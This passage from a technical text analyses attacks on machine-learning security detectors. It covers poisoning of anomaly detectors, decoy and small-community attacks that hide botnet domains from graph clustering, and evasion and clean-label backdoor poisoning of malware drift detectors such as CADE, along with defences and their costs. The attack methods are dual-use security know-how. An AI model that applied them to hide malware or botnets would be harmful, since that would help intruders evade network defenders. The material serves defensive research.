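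Averaging all past data also makes the detector slow to follow real changes in traffic, so a defender may prefer a window of fixed size. In the simplest version, the new point replaces one $n$th of the average, as in the office. Every attack point then moves the centre by the full $r/n$, and $i$ points move it by

$$r\,\frac{i}{n}.$$

The table shows how many points an attacker needs when $n = 1{,}000$.

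| Shift of the centre | All past data | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | about 200 | 180 |
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

A long memory is a strong defence against an attack that starts far from normal traffic, but it makes almost no difference to one that starts just outside the boundary. In Kloft and Laskov's tests on web attacks, even the most distant type was typically only 0.18 radii outside the boundary. They had removed other differences so that only the malicious content distinguished the attacks from normal requests.

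The rule for discarding old points does not solve the problem either. Removing the oldest point or a random one lets the attacker make the same steady progress on average. Removing the stored point nearest to the new one slowed the attacker in simulations with few features, because a point at the edge then replaces another point near the edge and the centre hardly moves. With many features, even the nearest stored point is usually far away, so each replacement moves the centre a long way. Against real web traffic, with a window of 250 requests, the attacker succeeded after replacing no more than 35% of the window.

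Unlike imitation, shifting the normal profile lets the attacker send the final attack undisguised and with its full function. The points sent beforehand need not do any harm, but they must be real web requests with the right features, which is again the inverse feature-mapping problem. Kloft and Laskov approximated them by joining pieces of normal requests, which made the resulting requests long and therefore conspicuous.

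### An attacker with only part of the traffic

These calculations assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. In practice, other users send normal requests at the same time, and each one pulls the centre back. Suppose the attacker controls a fraction $\nu$ of the points, and the centre has already moved by $D$ radii. An attack point pushes it outward by $1/n$ radii. A normal point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the centre back by $D/n$. The two effects balance when

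$$\nu\cdot\frac{1}{n}=(1-\nu)\cdot\frac{D}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected shift never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by an average of 0.053 radii, and one who controls 20% can move it by 0.25. Moving it by five radii would take five sixths of all traffic. The limit applies to the average, so a single attack could move the centre slightly further, but the variation becomes very small for large windows.

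This bound assumes that the detector always accepts normal points. As the centre moves, some normal traffic on the far side falls outside the radius. The detector rejects it, and it no longer pulls the centre back, so the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second safeguard. If the false-alarm rate rises above a limit $\alpha$, the defender stops updating the profile and restores a safe version. The expected shift then cannot exceed

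$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With an attacker controlling 10% of the traffic and a 0.5% limit on false alarms, this gives 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 under the simpler formula.

They tested the bounds on 2,950 normal web requests from a German research institute and 20 types of attack. The results table shows that the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack, although the paper's text gives a range of 5% to 20%. For one attack, the formula predicted a minimum of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

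How much traffic a 15% share represents depends on the site. Reaching that share on a popular website would take many requests, but a small internal server might receive only a few requests an hour. An attacker could also combine imitation with shifting the normal profile. If imitation halved the distance of the hardest attack from 0.18 to 0.09 radii, the necessary share would fall from about 15% to about 8%.

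The bounds suggest several defences. A larger window slows the attacker but also makes the detector adapt more slowly. Limiting how much traffic an outsider can contribute lowers the maximum shift, although Kloft and Laskov consider this insufficient alone. They recommend holding back new data, for a day if necessary, and updating the profile only when there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate.

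This last defence depends on knowing which alarms are false. It also lets an attacker stop the updates by causing false alarms. The centre would then be safe, but the profile would become outdated as normal traffic changed, and false alarms would increase.

### The boiling frog

The bounds above apply to a detector with a fixed radius. Rubinstein and colleagues studied poisoning of detectors that use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. These detectors treat the main directions as the normal pattern of traffic and measure how much of each new observation lies outside them. In the attack they named "boiling frog", the attacker increases the interference slowly enough that each round of retraining accepts it.

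An example with two network routes shows why patience helps the attacker. Traffic on route A normally swings by 10 units above and below its average, and traffic on route B by 1. The detector keeps one main direction, which is route A because its traffic varies more. It flags traffic on route B that differs from the average by more than three times the usual swing, and it relearns both the direction and the limit every week. The attacker wants to flood route B with 100 units of traffic.

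The detector's limit is 3 units, so a sudden swing of 16 on route B would raise an alarm. The attacker instead adds bursts of traffic that increase the swing to 2 in the first week. This raises no alarm, and the detector relearns its limit as 6. The attacker then raises the swing to 4, 8 and 16 in the following weeks, each time staying below the latest limit. After the fourth week, route B varies more than route A, so PCA makes route B the main direction. The detector now measures only route A and misses the flood on route B.

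If the radius is fixed, each attack point can move the centre by at most $r/n$. Here the limit grows with the poisoned data, so the attacker can double the interference every week. Fixing the limit in advance would prevent this, but would cause false alarms if normal traffic on route B grew. The defender could also compare the current profile with one from several months earlier, which would make the change obvious, but someone would still have to decide whether it was legitimate.

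### Checking how clients use a service

More recent detectors look for evidence that is harder to imitate than byte frequencies. IDSMorph, which Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *IDSMorph*, describe, builds a separate profile for each service, such as a particular website. It ignores the content of packets and records only their size, timing and direction, so replacing the bytes as in the attack on PAYL would change nothing that it measures. (Padding would, because it changes the packet sizes.)

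IDSMorph also records which clients use which services, in a graph whose nodes are clients and services and whose links are the connections between them. A neural network combines each connection with information about the nodes around it. IDSMorph then compares connections with others to the same service and with connections to similar services elsewhere. It also compares each client's sequence of connections with those of other clients, both within one service and across all services. It raises an alarm if any of these four comparisons gives an abnormal result.

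IDSMorph finds the normal centre for each comparison by clustering the recent data with a density method and taking the centroid of the largest cluster. A few outlying attack points can pull an ordinary average towards them, but points outside the largest cluster have no effect on that cluster's centroid. A poisoner therefore has to get points into the largest cluster or create a larger one.

Fu and colleagues tested IDSMorph against two kinds of imitation. In the first, the attacker knew the normal traffic patterns fully and shaped malicious packets to match them, and IDSMorph's performance fell by less than 2 points out of 100. In the second, the attacker also copied how legitimate users interact with services, and performance fell by less than 3 points. In a related test of three evasion methods, the 16 older detectors lost more than 66 points on the F1 score, which combines the share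 of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

The interaction data seem to matter, since removing the part of IDSMorph that uses them lowered the F1 score by about 13 points in ordinary tests, and removing the changing profiles lowered it by about 21. But Fu and colleagues caution that their result on interaction imitation applies only to the strategy they tested, in which the simulated traffic still differed from the multi-step behaviour of real users. An attacker who coordinated the imitation across several services might remove the evidence that IDSMorph relies on.

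They also assume that harmless behaviour dominates every group from which IDSMorph learns a centre, and that the attacker controls fewer than half the devices. Comparing similar services can reveal that one of them has a corrupted profile, but not if the attacker dominates the whole group. Fu and colleagues list sustained poisoning as an unsolved problem. The update rule may make a slow attack easier. IDSMorph uses stored earlier centres to smooth out brief changes, but it adopts the new centre directly when a statistical test indicates a lasting trend, which a patient attacker could produce.

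IDSMorph is also weak on rarely used services, because it skips a comparison until it has enough data to form a centre. Connections also vary more and give less stable profiles when a service uses HTTP/2, a version of the web protocol that mixes several exchanges in one connection.

In a month-long trial at a research organisation, where security testers chose their own attacks and timing, IDSMorph detected every recorded attack, and about one alarm in 10,000 was false. The researchers used the known attack times and addresses to score the results, but not to build IDSMorph's profiles. However, recorded malicious traffic made up less than 0.0005% of the total, so the trial was probably a weak test of sustained poisoning. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack records do not prove that the rest of the traffic was harmless.

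## Botnet domains hidden from a graph-clustering system

Skillicorn argues that records of who contacts whom are hard to fake, but this assumes that people choose their contacts individually. A botnet's operator has more control because the same malware determines what every infected computer contacts. In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) tested how an operator could use that control against Pleiades, a commercially deployed system that finds botnets by clustering failed domain look-ups.

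### How Pleiades finds infected computers

Infected computers must find the server that sends them commands. If the malware always used the same domain name, defenders could block that name. Many botnets therefore use a domain generation algorithm, which produces a list of new names from a starting value such as the date. The operator registers a few of the names, and the infected computers try names in turn until one works. One version of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 names a day and tried 500 of them.

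Most look-ups of the domain names that botnet malware generates fail because nobody has registered the name. In 2012, Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues proposed using these failures as evidence of infection in *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots*. Computers with the same malware fail on many of the same names, whereas people rarely make the same typing error on the same day. In 15 months at a large North American internet provider, their system, Pleiades, found twelve domain generation algorithms that were new to it, six of which nobody had reported before. The groups of infected computers were small, averaging 32 computers on the day of discovery, with only five in one case.

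Chen and colleagues built a simplified version of Pleiades that draws a graph linking each computer to the domain names it looked up without success, leaving out computers with only one such name. It then embeds the names so that those looked up by the same computers lie close together, and groups them with X-means, a version of k-means that sets the number of clusters automatically. A classifier uses the text of the names in each cluster, including their length and how random they look, to assign the cluster to a known malware family or a harmless class.

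The last stage depends on the clustering because its measurements describe a set of names. A single odd name is weak evidence of a botnet, and harmless software can produce odd names too. For example, the Chrome browser looks up three random-looking names each time it starts to test the network, and the original Pleiades misclassified these as botnet domains until its designers added them to the harmless class.

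The data came from a large telecommunications company and covered 12 days in December 2016. On an average day, about 262,000 computers looked up 1.8 million different domain names that did not exist.

### Why one sample is not enough to calculate the features

Chen and colleagues call a feature local if it can be calculated from one object, and global if it depends on all the objects in the data. Byte frequencies in a network packet are local, while a domain name's position in Pleiades is global because it depends on what every other computer looked up.

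The reason lies in how the embedding method, singular value decomposition (SVD), works. The defender makes a table with a row for each computer and a column for each domain name. SVD finds the strongest patterns in the table and represents each name by how much it contributes to each pattern. If the table contains only ones and zeros, and $n$ computers all look up the same $m$ names and nothing else, the strength of their pattern is $\sqrt{nm}$.

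Suppose a network has three such groups: nine computers that share 100 names, five that share 20, and two that share 8. The strengths are 30, 10 and 4. If the defender keeps only the two strongest patterns, the names in the first two groups get distinct positions, but the last eight names get only zeros, as do all other names with weak patterns. If somebody then cleaned the nine computers in the first group, the pair's pattern would become the second strongest and its names would get a position of their own, although the pair had not changed its behaviour. (Pleiades uses weights instead of ones, so the actual strengths differ.)

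The number of patterns kept is called the rank. Chen and colleagues set it to 35 the usual way, by finding the point where further patterns added little. Names with weak patterns ended up in one cluster of tens of thousands, which practitioners call the "death star". The classifier can't identify a botnet in such a mixture.

An attacker who can see only their own infected computers therefore can't tell how the system will cluster their names. Chen and colleagues tested three levels of knowledge. An attacker with minimal knowledge has data from their own infected computers and from public sources. One with moderate knowledge also has a surrogate dataset, here records from a US university with 8,782 computers and 210,000 failed names. Only 227 of those names also appeared in the company's data. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the company's data.

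Even the attacker with "minimal" knowledge is well informed. At all three levels, the attacker knows the features, the algorithms and their settings, and can test clusters on the defender's classifier or a close imitation. The minimal-knowledge attacker has all four kinds of knowledge that Biggio and colleagues listed, except for most of the data.

### Filling the clusters with decoys

In the first attack, targeted noise injection, the malware looks up a harmless-looking decoy name for each name it really uses. The same infected computers look up both, so the two names have identical columns in the table. SVD gives identical columns identical positions, so no clustering of those positions can separate the names. The infected group still forms a cluster, but at least half of its names are decoys, and the classifier measures the real and decoy names together.

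Chen and colleagues used 267 clusters from four malware families. The classifier mislabelled one of them before the attack and all of them after it, at every level of attacker knowledge.

The attacker with minimal knowledge generated decoys from common words. For 84% of the resulting clusters, the classifier's estimated probability for the correct family fell to zero, and Chen and colleagues count these clusters as too noisy to use. Two decoys for each real name raised the share only to 87%.

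Better knowledge made little difference, with a median estimate of 0% for minimal knowledge and 10% for perfect knowledge. The attacker with perfect knowledge used unpopular names that other computers on the network were already failing to find, so its decoys were not exact twins of the real names. An attacker who invents new names gets exact twins without seeing anyone else's data, which may be why the least informed attacker did so well.

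This attack makes infected computers more conspicuous because they look up more names that fail to resolve. On this network, ten different failed names in a day put a computer at the 95th percentile for failed names. About 91% of infected computers were at or above that level before the attack, and one decoy per name raised their average rank by only 0.11 percentile points. The other 9% rose from about the 70th percentile to the 89th with one decoy per name, or to the 94th with two.

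Chen and colleagues conclude that the decoys add few enough failed names for the attack to be practical. A defender who investigated the 5% of computers with the most failed names would have about 13,000 to check each day. But a defender might notice the decoys in ways this count doesn't measure, such as by seeing infected computers suddenly look up a new style of name.

### Dissolving the infected group

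In the second, small-community attack, the operator weakens the links within the infected group. The infected computers look up fewer domains, or fewer computers look up each domain, until the embedding no longer represents the group separately. The group's domains then join the death star or scatter among other mixed clusters.

Chen and colleagues tested this on ten computers infected with the Suppobox malware, which together looked up 618 names. They varied the number of names from 1 to 618 and the number of computers looking up each name from 1 to 10, which gives 6,180 combinations. An attack succeeded only if every malicious name ended up in the death star or in a cluster that the classifier failed to link to Suppobox.

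About 75% of the 6,180 combinations succeeded, which is the evasion rate for an attacker with minimal knowledge, who has to pick one at random and cannot check the result. This rate does not estimate how often real attackers would succeed, because many of the successful combinations leave the operator with very few names or links, and a real operator would not choose every combination with equal probability.

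To measure the cost, Chen and colleagues used the density of the group,

$$D = \frac{\text{links between infected computers and malicious names}}{\text{number of computers} \times \text{number of names}},$$

where the bottom line always uses the original ten computers and 618 names. Before the attack, the density was 0.48, or roughly 2,970 of the 6,180 possible links. The attacker could hide the group by cutting the number of names to 380 and having all ten computers look up each one. That makes 3,800 links and a density of 0.61, so by this measure the attack was free.

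The operator loses 238 names, but the density does not reflect this loss because the remaining names gain links. Spare names help a botnet survive when defenders block or take over some of them, so a shorter list makes the botnet easier to disable. Keeping more names was possible but required more coordination. With 460 names, for example, only five computers could look up each one.

An attacker with moderate knowledge could plan the attack on the university's data, and every combination that worked there also worked on the company's network. The university's smaller size helped. When Chen and colleagues kept only 10% of the company's computers, most combinations failed, and more succeeded as the network grew. An attacker whose surrogate is smaller than the target will therefore tend to give up more domain names than necessary, while one whose surrogate is larger might give up too few.

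### SVD, community detection and node2vec

Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with two other ways of grouping names. One of them, community detection, starts with every computer and name in its own community and merges communities as long as this increases the density of links within them compared with links between them. It works directly on the graph instead of compressing it into a few patterns, so a small, separate group stays visible.

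To hide from community detection, the operator would have to split the group into pieces too small for the classifier to recognise. In effect, each infected computer would need its own domain generation algorithm. Chen and colleagues thought this would take too much effort for an attacker and did not run the small-community attack against this method.

The third method, node2vec, takes random walks through the graph and gives similar embeddings to nodes with similar surroundings on those walks. Small groups can still escape detection because the walks may rarely visit them. The attack was certain to work only if the operator kept no more than about 40 names or, in nearly all cases, if only one computer looked up each name. Otherwise, success depended on the walks, so an operator who stayed hidden one day might be exposed the next.

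| | SVD | Community detection | node2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters labelled correctly before the decoys | 99.6% | 80% | 89% |
| Clusters labelled correctly after the decoys | 0% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Small-community combinations that succeeded | 75% | Not tested | 71% |
| Smallest loss of density that guaranteed success | 0 | Not tested | 0.415 |

Decoys defeated all three methods, as the twin columns would suggest, because all three group domain names only by who looks them up. The small-community attack showed clearer differences between the methods. Its success rates against SVD and node2vec were close, but to guarantee success against node2vec, the operator had to give up most of the group's links. Community detection was the most resistant, although it labelled the fewest clusters correctly on clean data. Chen and colleagues think defenders are more likely to choose an embedding method,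 because those methods produce cleaner clusters, and they recommend node2vec.

### The defences and what they cost

Chen and colleagues countered decoys by retraining the classifier on clusters that contained them. Its accuracy on data with decoys rose from 2% to 98% under community detection and from 0.8% to 98% under node2vec. They summarise this as leaving only 0.2% of clusters too noisy to use. In a harder test, they trained the classifier on clusters with one decoy per name and tested it on clusters with two. It mislabelled an average of 7.3% of them, compared with all of them before retraining.

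The retrained classifier raised more false alarms in most cases. For the Pykspa family, the false alarm rate rose from 0.32% to between 1.46% and 1.64%, depending on the type of decoy used in training. For Suppobox, it rose from zero to as much as 1.23%. These rates are low, but a large network produces many harmless clusters, so even a low rate can mean many false alarms.

Retraining also leaves the decoys in the clusters. It teaches the classifier to recognise a mixture it has seen, and an attacker can change the mixture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect a sudden drop in accuracy to alert the defender to new decoys. But the defender would need labelled examples to notice the drop, and these are scarce for a new botnet. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) similarly criticises research on classifiers for generated names, because most studies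 propose an attack, retrain the classifier on it and measure the improvement, which does not show how the classifier would handle an attack it has not seen.

The defender can respond to the small-community attack by keeping more patterns in the embedding, so that weaker groups remain visible. The table shows how this affected the Suppobox operator, whose group started with a density of 0.48.

| Rank of the SVD | Highest density at which the group joined the death star | Smallest loss of density |
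|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

At a rank of 200, the operator could keep only 60 of the 618 names, even with all ten computers looking up each one, and lost 79% of the group's links. Chen and colleagues recommend this rank because the share of successful combinations stopped falling there. The defences reduced that share from 75% to 25%. At 300, the operator had to give up less to hide. A higher rank is therefore not always safer, and a defender has to test the setting on their own network.

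Changing node2vec's settings helped less. Shortening the walks from 20 steps to 12 reduced the attack's success rate from about 62% to 51%, perhaps because long walks favour large communities. In both cases, the defender has to simulate the attack to choose the setting. Chen and colleagues give no figures for how well Pleiades groups ordinary botnets at a rank of 200, so the effect of this defence on everyday detection is unclear.

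### A check that the rebuilt system left out

The original Pleiades might have resisted these attacks better because it clustered domain names twice, once by the computers that looked them up and once by their text. It kept only the names that both clusterings grouped together, and discarded any such group with fewer than 40 names. The steps Chen and colleagues list for their simplified version include only the clustering by computers.

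Antonakakis and colleagues had foreseen decoys and expected this check to remove those made by a different algorithm, since their text would look different. Chen and colleagues used decoys of this kind. The check might still fail, because Pleiades measured the text of names in batches of ten. A batch that contained both real names and decoys might look like neither, and batches with the same mixture could form their own cluster.

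The check might also recover a group from the death star. If all 380 remaining Suppobox names join the death star and their text is similar enough to form a cluster, that cluster and the death star will share all 380 names, well above the minimum of 40. An operator could respond by keeping fewer than 40 names or by generating names that resemble ordinary typing errors. Neither team tested these possibilities, so the success rates of Chen and colleagues apply only to clustering based on computers and may overstate the danger to the full system.

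Antonakakis and colleagues were more worried about decoys from the same algorithm with a different starting value, because the text of those decoys would match the real names. Chen and colleagues found malware that did this. Pykspa generates two lists that look alike to a human analyst and looks up both, along with some harmless names. Qakbot generates useless extra names when it detects that it is running in an analyst's sandbox. Chen and colleagues describe these efforts as still simple and unsuccessful. But some new algorithms got past their classifier by adding an extra label at the front of each name, until the researchers retrained it on examples.

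### Only one of the attacks is obfuscation

The small-community attack fits the definition of obfuscation because the operator changes how their own computers behave so that the malicious domain names join a large existing cluster, while other names stay grouped as before. The loss of density serves as the perturbation budget, since a botnet that loses too many links stops being useful. The attack fits the definition less closely when the malicious names scatter among several mixed clusters, because the operator has not chosen where they go.

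Noise injection has the same aim but only resembles obfuscation. The malicious names don't move to a harmless cluster. They stay together, and the attacker brings harmless names to them, so that the classifier misjudges the cluster. Adding samples is also how a poisoner works, and if the decoys are names that other people's computers already look up, the attack may change the grouping of those names too. (Chen and colleagues call both attacks exploratory, a label that depends on the dispute over whether clustering has a test phase.)

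A better classifier can recognise a polluted cluster because the malicious names are still grouped together in it. It helps little when those names are mixed in with tens of thousands of others, so the defender has to change the embedding instead.

### Later work on hiding in graphs

Newer detectors often use graph neural networks, which combine information about each node with information about its neighbours. In *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection*, Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues (2023) attacked one that labels domains as malicious or harmless, based partly on their links to known malicious domains. The attack evades a trained classifier rather than a clustering system, but the attacker again has to hide a whole group of domains.

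Hiding the domains one at a time worked badly. A change that made one domain look harmless could make its neighbours look more suspicious, and the success rate fell as the attacker altered more domains. If the attacker's domains were not linked to each other, the changes also caused the detector to flag harmless neighbours, which could draw attention. Nazzal and colleagues therefore used a surrogate model, trained on the detector's outputs, to choose changes that helped hide each domain and its neighbours together. The attacker could edit only some of a domain's features and links.

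In one test with 100 known malicious domains, the detector caught about 93 before the attack. Changing the features hid about 72 of them and exposed one that the detector had missed, leaving about 23 detected. In another test, Nazzal and colleagues registered 100 domains of their own. The attack hid about 24 of the 30 that the detector had flagged, but exposed about nine others. The first test is more informative because the detector had little reason to flag the registered domains, which had never taken part in a real attack. They also report that the attack got past defences that look for outliers or remove suspicious links.

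Some people have good reasons to hide a group. Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026), in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, study a network operator who wants to stop outsiders from identifying a sensitive group, such as connected equipment in critical infrastructure. They use two existing measures of how well a group is hidden. Let $C^*$ be the group, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of communities that the outsider finds, and $n$ the number of nodes. With more than one community, and some nodes outside the group, the measures are

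$$M_1 = \frac{(\text{number of communities containing members of } C^*) - 1}{(|\mathcal{C}|-1)\,\max_i |C_i \cap C^*|}, \qquad M_2 = \sum_{C_i \cap C^* \neq \emptyset} \frac{|C_i \setminus C^*|}{n-|C^*|}.$$

$M_1$ measures how widely the group is spread, and $M_2$ measures how many outsiders share its communities. Suppose a group of ten is in a network with 100 other nodes and five communities. If all ten join a community with 60 outsiders, as in a death star, $M_1$ is 0 and $M_2$ is 0.6. If two members join each of the five communities, $M_1$ is 0.5 and $M_2$ is 1. But a high $M_2$ alone doesn't show that the group is hidden. $M_2$ is also 0.6 if one member joins the 60 outsiders and the other nine stay in a community by themselves, where they are easy to find.

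Manatova and colleagues found that groups were hardest to hide when they had few links to the rest of the network or when their features differed sharply from those of their neighbours. Their method removes links inside the group, adds links to outsiders and adjusts some features. It hid groups at least as well as an older method that changes only links, and the gains were largest for groups that were isolated and distinctive.

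A botnet that uses random-looking names is both isolated and distinctive, since few other computers look up the same names. This suggests a detector should combine the links with the text of the names, as the original Pleiades did. The comparison is limited because a network operator can rearrange links that a botnet's operator cannot reach. But decoys already in use on the network would add outside links, and names made from common words would make the botnet's features less distinctive.

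*Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) treats hiding and detection as a game in which the attacker learns small changes that help a chosen group escape, and the defender learns a detector whose communities stay nearly the same despite those changes. In its transaction-network example, a robust detector still puts the criminals in one community after they remove a link. Retraining Pleiades's classifier, by contrast, left the clusters as easy to disturb as before.

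## Malware hidden from detectors of unfamiliar software

Malware classifiers become less accurate over time because both malware and harmless software keep changing, a problem researchers call concept drift. Some defenders therefore run a second model, a drift detector, alongside the classifier. It flags files unlike the training data, which the classifier is likely to misclassify, and sends them to a human analyst. Malware gets past both models only if the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector doesn't flag it as unfamiliar.

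Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested whether an attacker could pass both. They ran evasion and poisoning attacks against the same systems and made the same change to the files in each attack. Both attacks are meant to hide malware. The poisoning trains the models to accept files that carry the change, whereas the poisoning of Malheur spoiled its clusters.

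The researchers knew of no earlier attack on a malware drift detector. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) had measured how injected samples reduced the accuracy of drift detection, but on network traffic and web addresses.

### How CADE measures unfamiliarity

One of the two detectors they attacked was CADE, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of the same name. CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network whose encoder compresses a file's features into a short embedding and whose decoder rebuilds the features from it. Training minimises

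$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2+y_{ij}\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2\right],$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt version of file $x$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of files $i$ and $j$. The label $y_{ij}$ is 0 if the two files belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. The first term, the reconstruction loss, makes the embedding keep enough detail to rebuild each file. The second, the contrastive loss, pulls files of one class together and pushes different classes apart until they are at least $m$ from each other. Each class then forms a tight cluster.

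For each class, CADE finds the centroid and the median distance $\tilde d_i$ of the training files from it. A new file at distance $d_i$ from the centroid gets the anomaly score

$$A_i=\frac{|d_i-\tilde d_i|}{b\,M_i},$$

where $b$ is a constant and $M_i$ is the median amount by which the training files' own distances differ from $\tilde d_i$. Dividing by $M_i$ gives a spread-out class a wider limit. (Yang, Lie and Papernot print the formula with $\tilde d_i$ in place of $M_i$.) CADE takes the file's lowest score across all classes and treats the file as drifting if that score exceeds 3.5.

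Suppose the embedding is a single number and five harmless training files lie at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Their centroid is 5, and their distances from it are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3. The median distance is 1. The distances differ from that median by 2, 0, 1, 0 and 2, so $M_i$ is also 1. With $b=1$, both versions of the formula give $|d_i-1|$. A new file at 8 scores 2 and passes. A file at 12 scores 6, so CADE flags it unless it lies near another class.

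A file exactly on the centroid scores 1, while files at 4 and 6 score 0. The formula gives the lowest scores to files at a typical distance from the centre, so an attacker who moves a file towards the centre can move it past the least suspicious position.

CADE was good at finding new kinds of malware. Yang, Guo and colleagues left one family at a time out of the training data and checked whether CADE flagged it. CADE's average F1 score was 0.96 on both Android malware and network attacks, compared with 0.80 and 0.65 for Transcend, an older detector. CADE scored 0.95 in a test on a security company's Windows malware, where it had learned 10 families and faced 160 new ones. But nobody had altered any of the samples in these tests to look familiar to CADE.

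### How Transcendent differs

The other detector was Transcendent, an improved version of Transcend that Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) presented in *Transcending Transcend*. It uses p-values from conformal prediction, a statistical method for judging how far to trust a prediction. A file's p-value for a class is the share of the class's training files that are at least as untypical of the class as the new file. Yang, Lie and Papernot combined the p-values into one score,

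$$p_{\text{predicted}}\times\left(1-\max p_{\text{other}}\right),$$

which is high when the file fits the class that the classifier chose and no other. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, the p-values for two classes are 0.32 and 0.08, which gives $0.32\times0.92=0.29$. The files with the lowest scores go to the analyst.

The result depends on how the defender measures "untypical". Yang, Lie and Papernot drew a flat boundary between harmless and malicious embeddings and treated a file as more typical of its class the farther it lay from the boundary on the correct side. To show the effect, the example now includes five malicious training files, at −2, −4, −5, −6 and −8, and a boundary at 0. The table shows both scores for a malicious file that the attacker has moved to the harmless side.

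| Position of the file | CADE score (high means drifting) | Transcendent score (low means drifting) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 6 | 1 |

No training file lies near 12, so CADE flags the file there. Transcendent gives it the best possible score because every harmless training file is closer to the boundary. CADE therefore catches an attacker who pushes too far, but this version of Transcendent does not.

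CADE has a different gap because it uses the lowest score across all classes. A file can pass by looking like familiar malware, even when the classifier has labelled it harmless. Transcendent, by contrast, checks the file against the predicted class. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) makes the related criticism that CADE's autoencoder is separate from the classifier it guards and may ignore the patterns that the classifier relies on.

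### The attacker's task

Yang, Lie and Papernot used two datasets. Bodmas contains Windows programs, with 4,741 malicious and 17,565 harmless files in the training set. Androzoo contains Android apps, with 4,542 malicious and 40,947 harmless ones. The attacker knew a random 10% of each class and used it to train surrogate models.

The defender's analyst usually inspected the 500 most unfamiliar files from one later month. That is 8% of the 6,212 Windows files and 12% of the 4,103 Android apps, a lot to check by hand. Malware escaped inspection if it looked more familiar than the 500th file, so the cut-off depended on the other files that month instead of being a fixed value such as 3.5. An attacker might exploit this by uploading hundreds of odd but harmless files to fill the analyst's queue, although the researchers did not test that.

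The attacker calculated a single change, $u$, to add to every malicious file. In one version, $u$ made a surrogate classifier as confident as possible that the malware was harmless. In the other, the attacker used the encoder $E$ of a surrogate autoencoder and looked for

$$\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E(x_{\text{malware}}+u)-c_{\text{harmless}}\rVert^2,$$

the change that brought malware closest to the centroid of the harmless files. This is the aim of obfuscation, but the models had already finished training, so the attack counts as evasion.

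As in the attack on Malheur, the attacker could only add to a program, so features could only increase. On Windows, the attacker could raise only 17 of the 2,381 features without damaging the file. On Android, the researchers let the attacker switch on any of 16,978 features, up to a limit of between 50 and 500. The Windows results are closer to what a real attacker could do, because some combinations of Android features may be hard to build into a working app.

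In the poisoning attack, the attacker added $u$ to harmless programs and uploaded them to a platform where defenders collect new samples. The defender correctly labelled them harmless and retrained both models on them. The attacker then added $u$ to malware, hoping that the models had learned to associate $u$ with harmless software. This is a clean-label backdoor because every training label is correct and $u$ acts as a secret trigger.

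### Success against the classifier alone

The table shows how much malware the classifier labelled harmless when the attacker had designed the change on a surrogate classifier. Each result is an average over 30 runs. The Windows limits apply to features rescaled to between 0 and 1. The poisoned training sets contained 1,000 Windows files or 4,000 Android apps from the attacker.

| Limit on the change | Evasion | Poisoning |
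|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Windows, 0.75 | 100% | 100% |
| Windows, 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 100% |

Seventeen features were enough to defeat the Windows classifier, so the restriction gave little protection. Poisoning helped most when the change was small. With the largest Windows change, the attack had a 100% success rate with 100 poisoned files, but evasion without poisoning had already reached 100%.

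Poisoning could even do worse than evasion. When the attacker designed the Windows change on the smaller of two surrogate autoencoders, evasion succeeded 92.5% of the time at a limit of 0.5, while poisoning with 1,000 files succeeded 84.7% of the time.

### Why larger changes can fail against CADE

Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. When malware also had to get past CADE, making an already large change larger could lower the overall success rate. The classifier still labelled nearly all the malware harmless, but CADE flagged more of it for the analyst.

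Yang, Lie and Papernot explain that large changes produce feature values unlike any in the training data, and the autoencoder places such files far from the harmless centroid. In the one-number example, the file has moved past 8 to 12. Changes designed on a surrogate classifier lost effectiveness faster than those designed on a surrogate autoencoder, because they were chosen to increase the classifier's confidence, regardless of distance from the centroid.

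Success also depended on which features the attacker could choose from. On Android, raising the limit from 50 features to 100 lowered the overall success rate for two of the three surrogates. The attacker was choosing from the 200 features that seemed most informative, and the extra ones did more to make the app unfamiliar than to make it look harmless. With a limit of 200 and a choice of 1,000 features, the success rate could rise again.

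This effect may arise partly because the attacker can only increase features. An attacker who cannot remove the signs of malware has to outweigh them by adding something else, and the additions can look strange too. The researchers did not test an attacker who could lower features, so it is unknown how much the restriction contributes.

A larger budget made the attack less effective, as it did with the handwritten 3s, but here the cause was overshooting rather than a lost bridge. The attacker optimises against a surrogate, and the change that looks best on the surrogate goes too far on the real detector. A better-informed attacker could stop earlier, so CADE's advantage depends partly on keeping its model and most of its training data secret.

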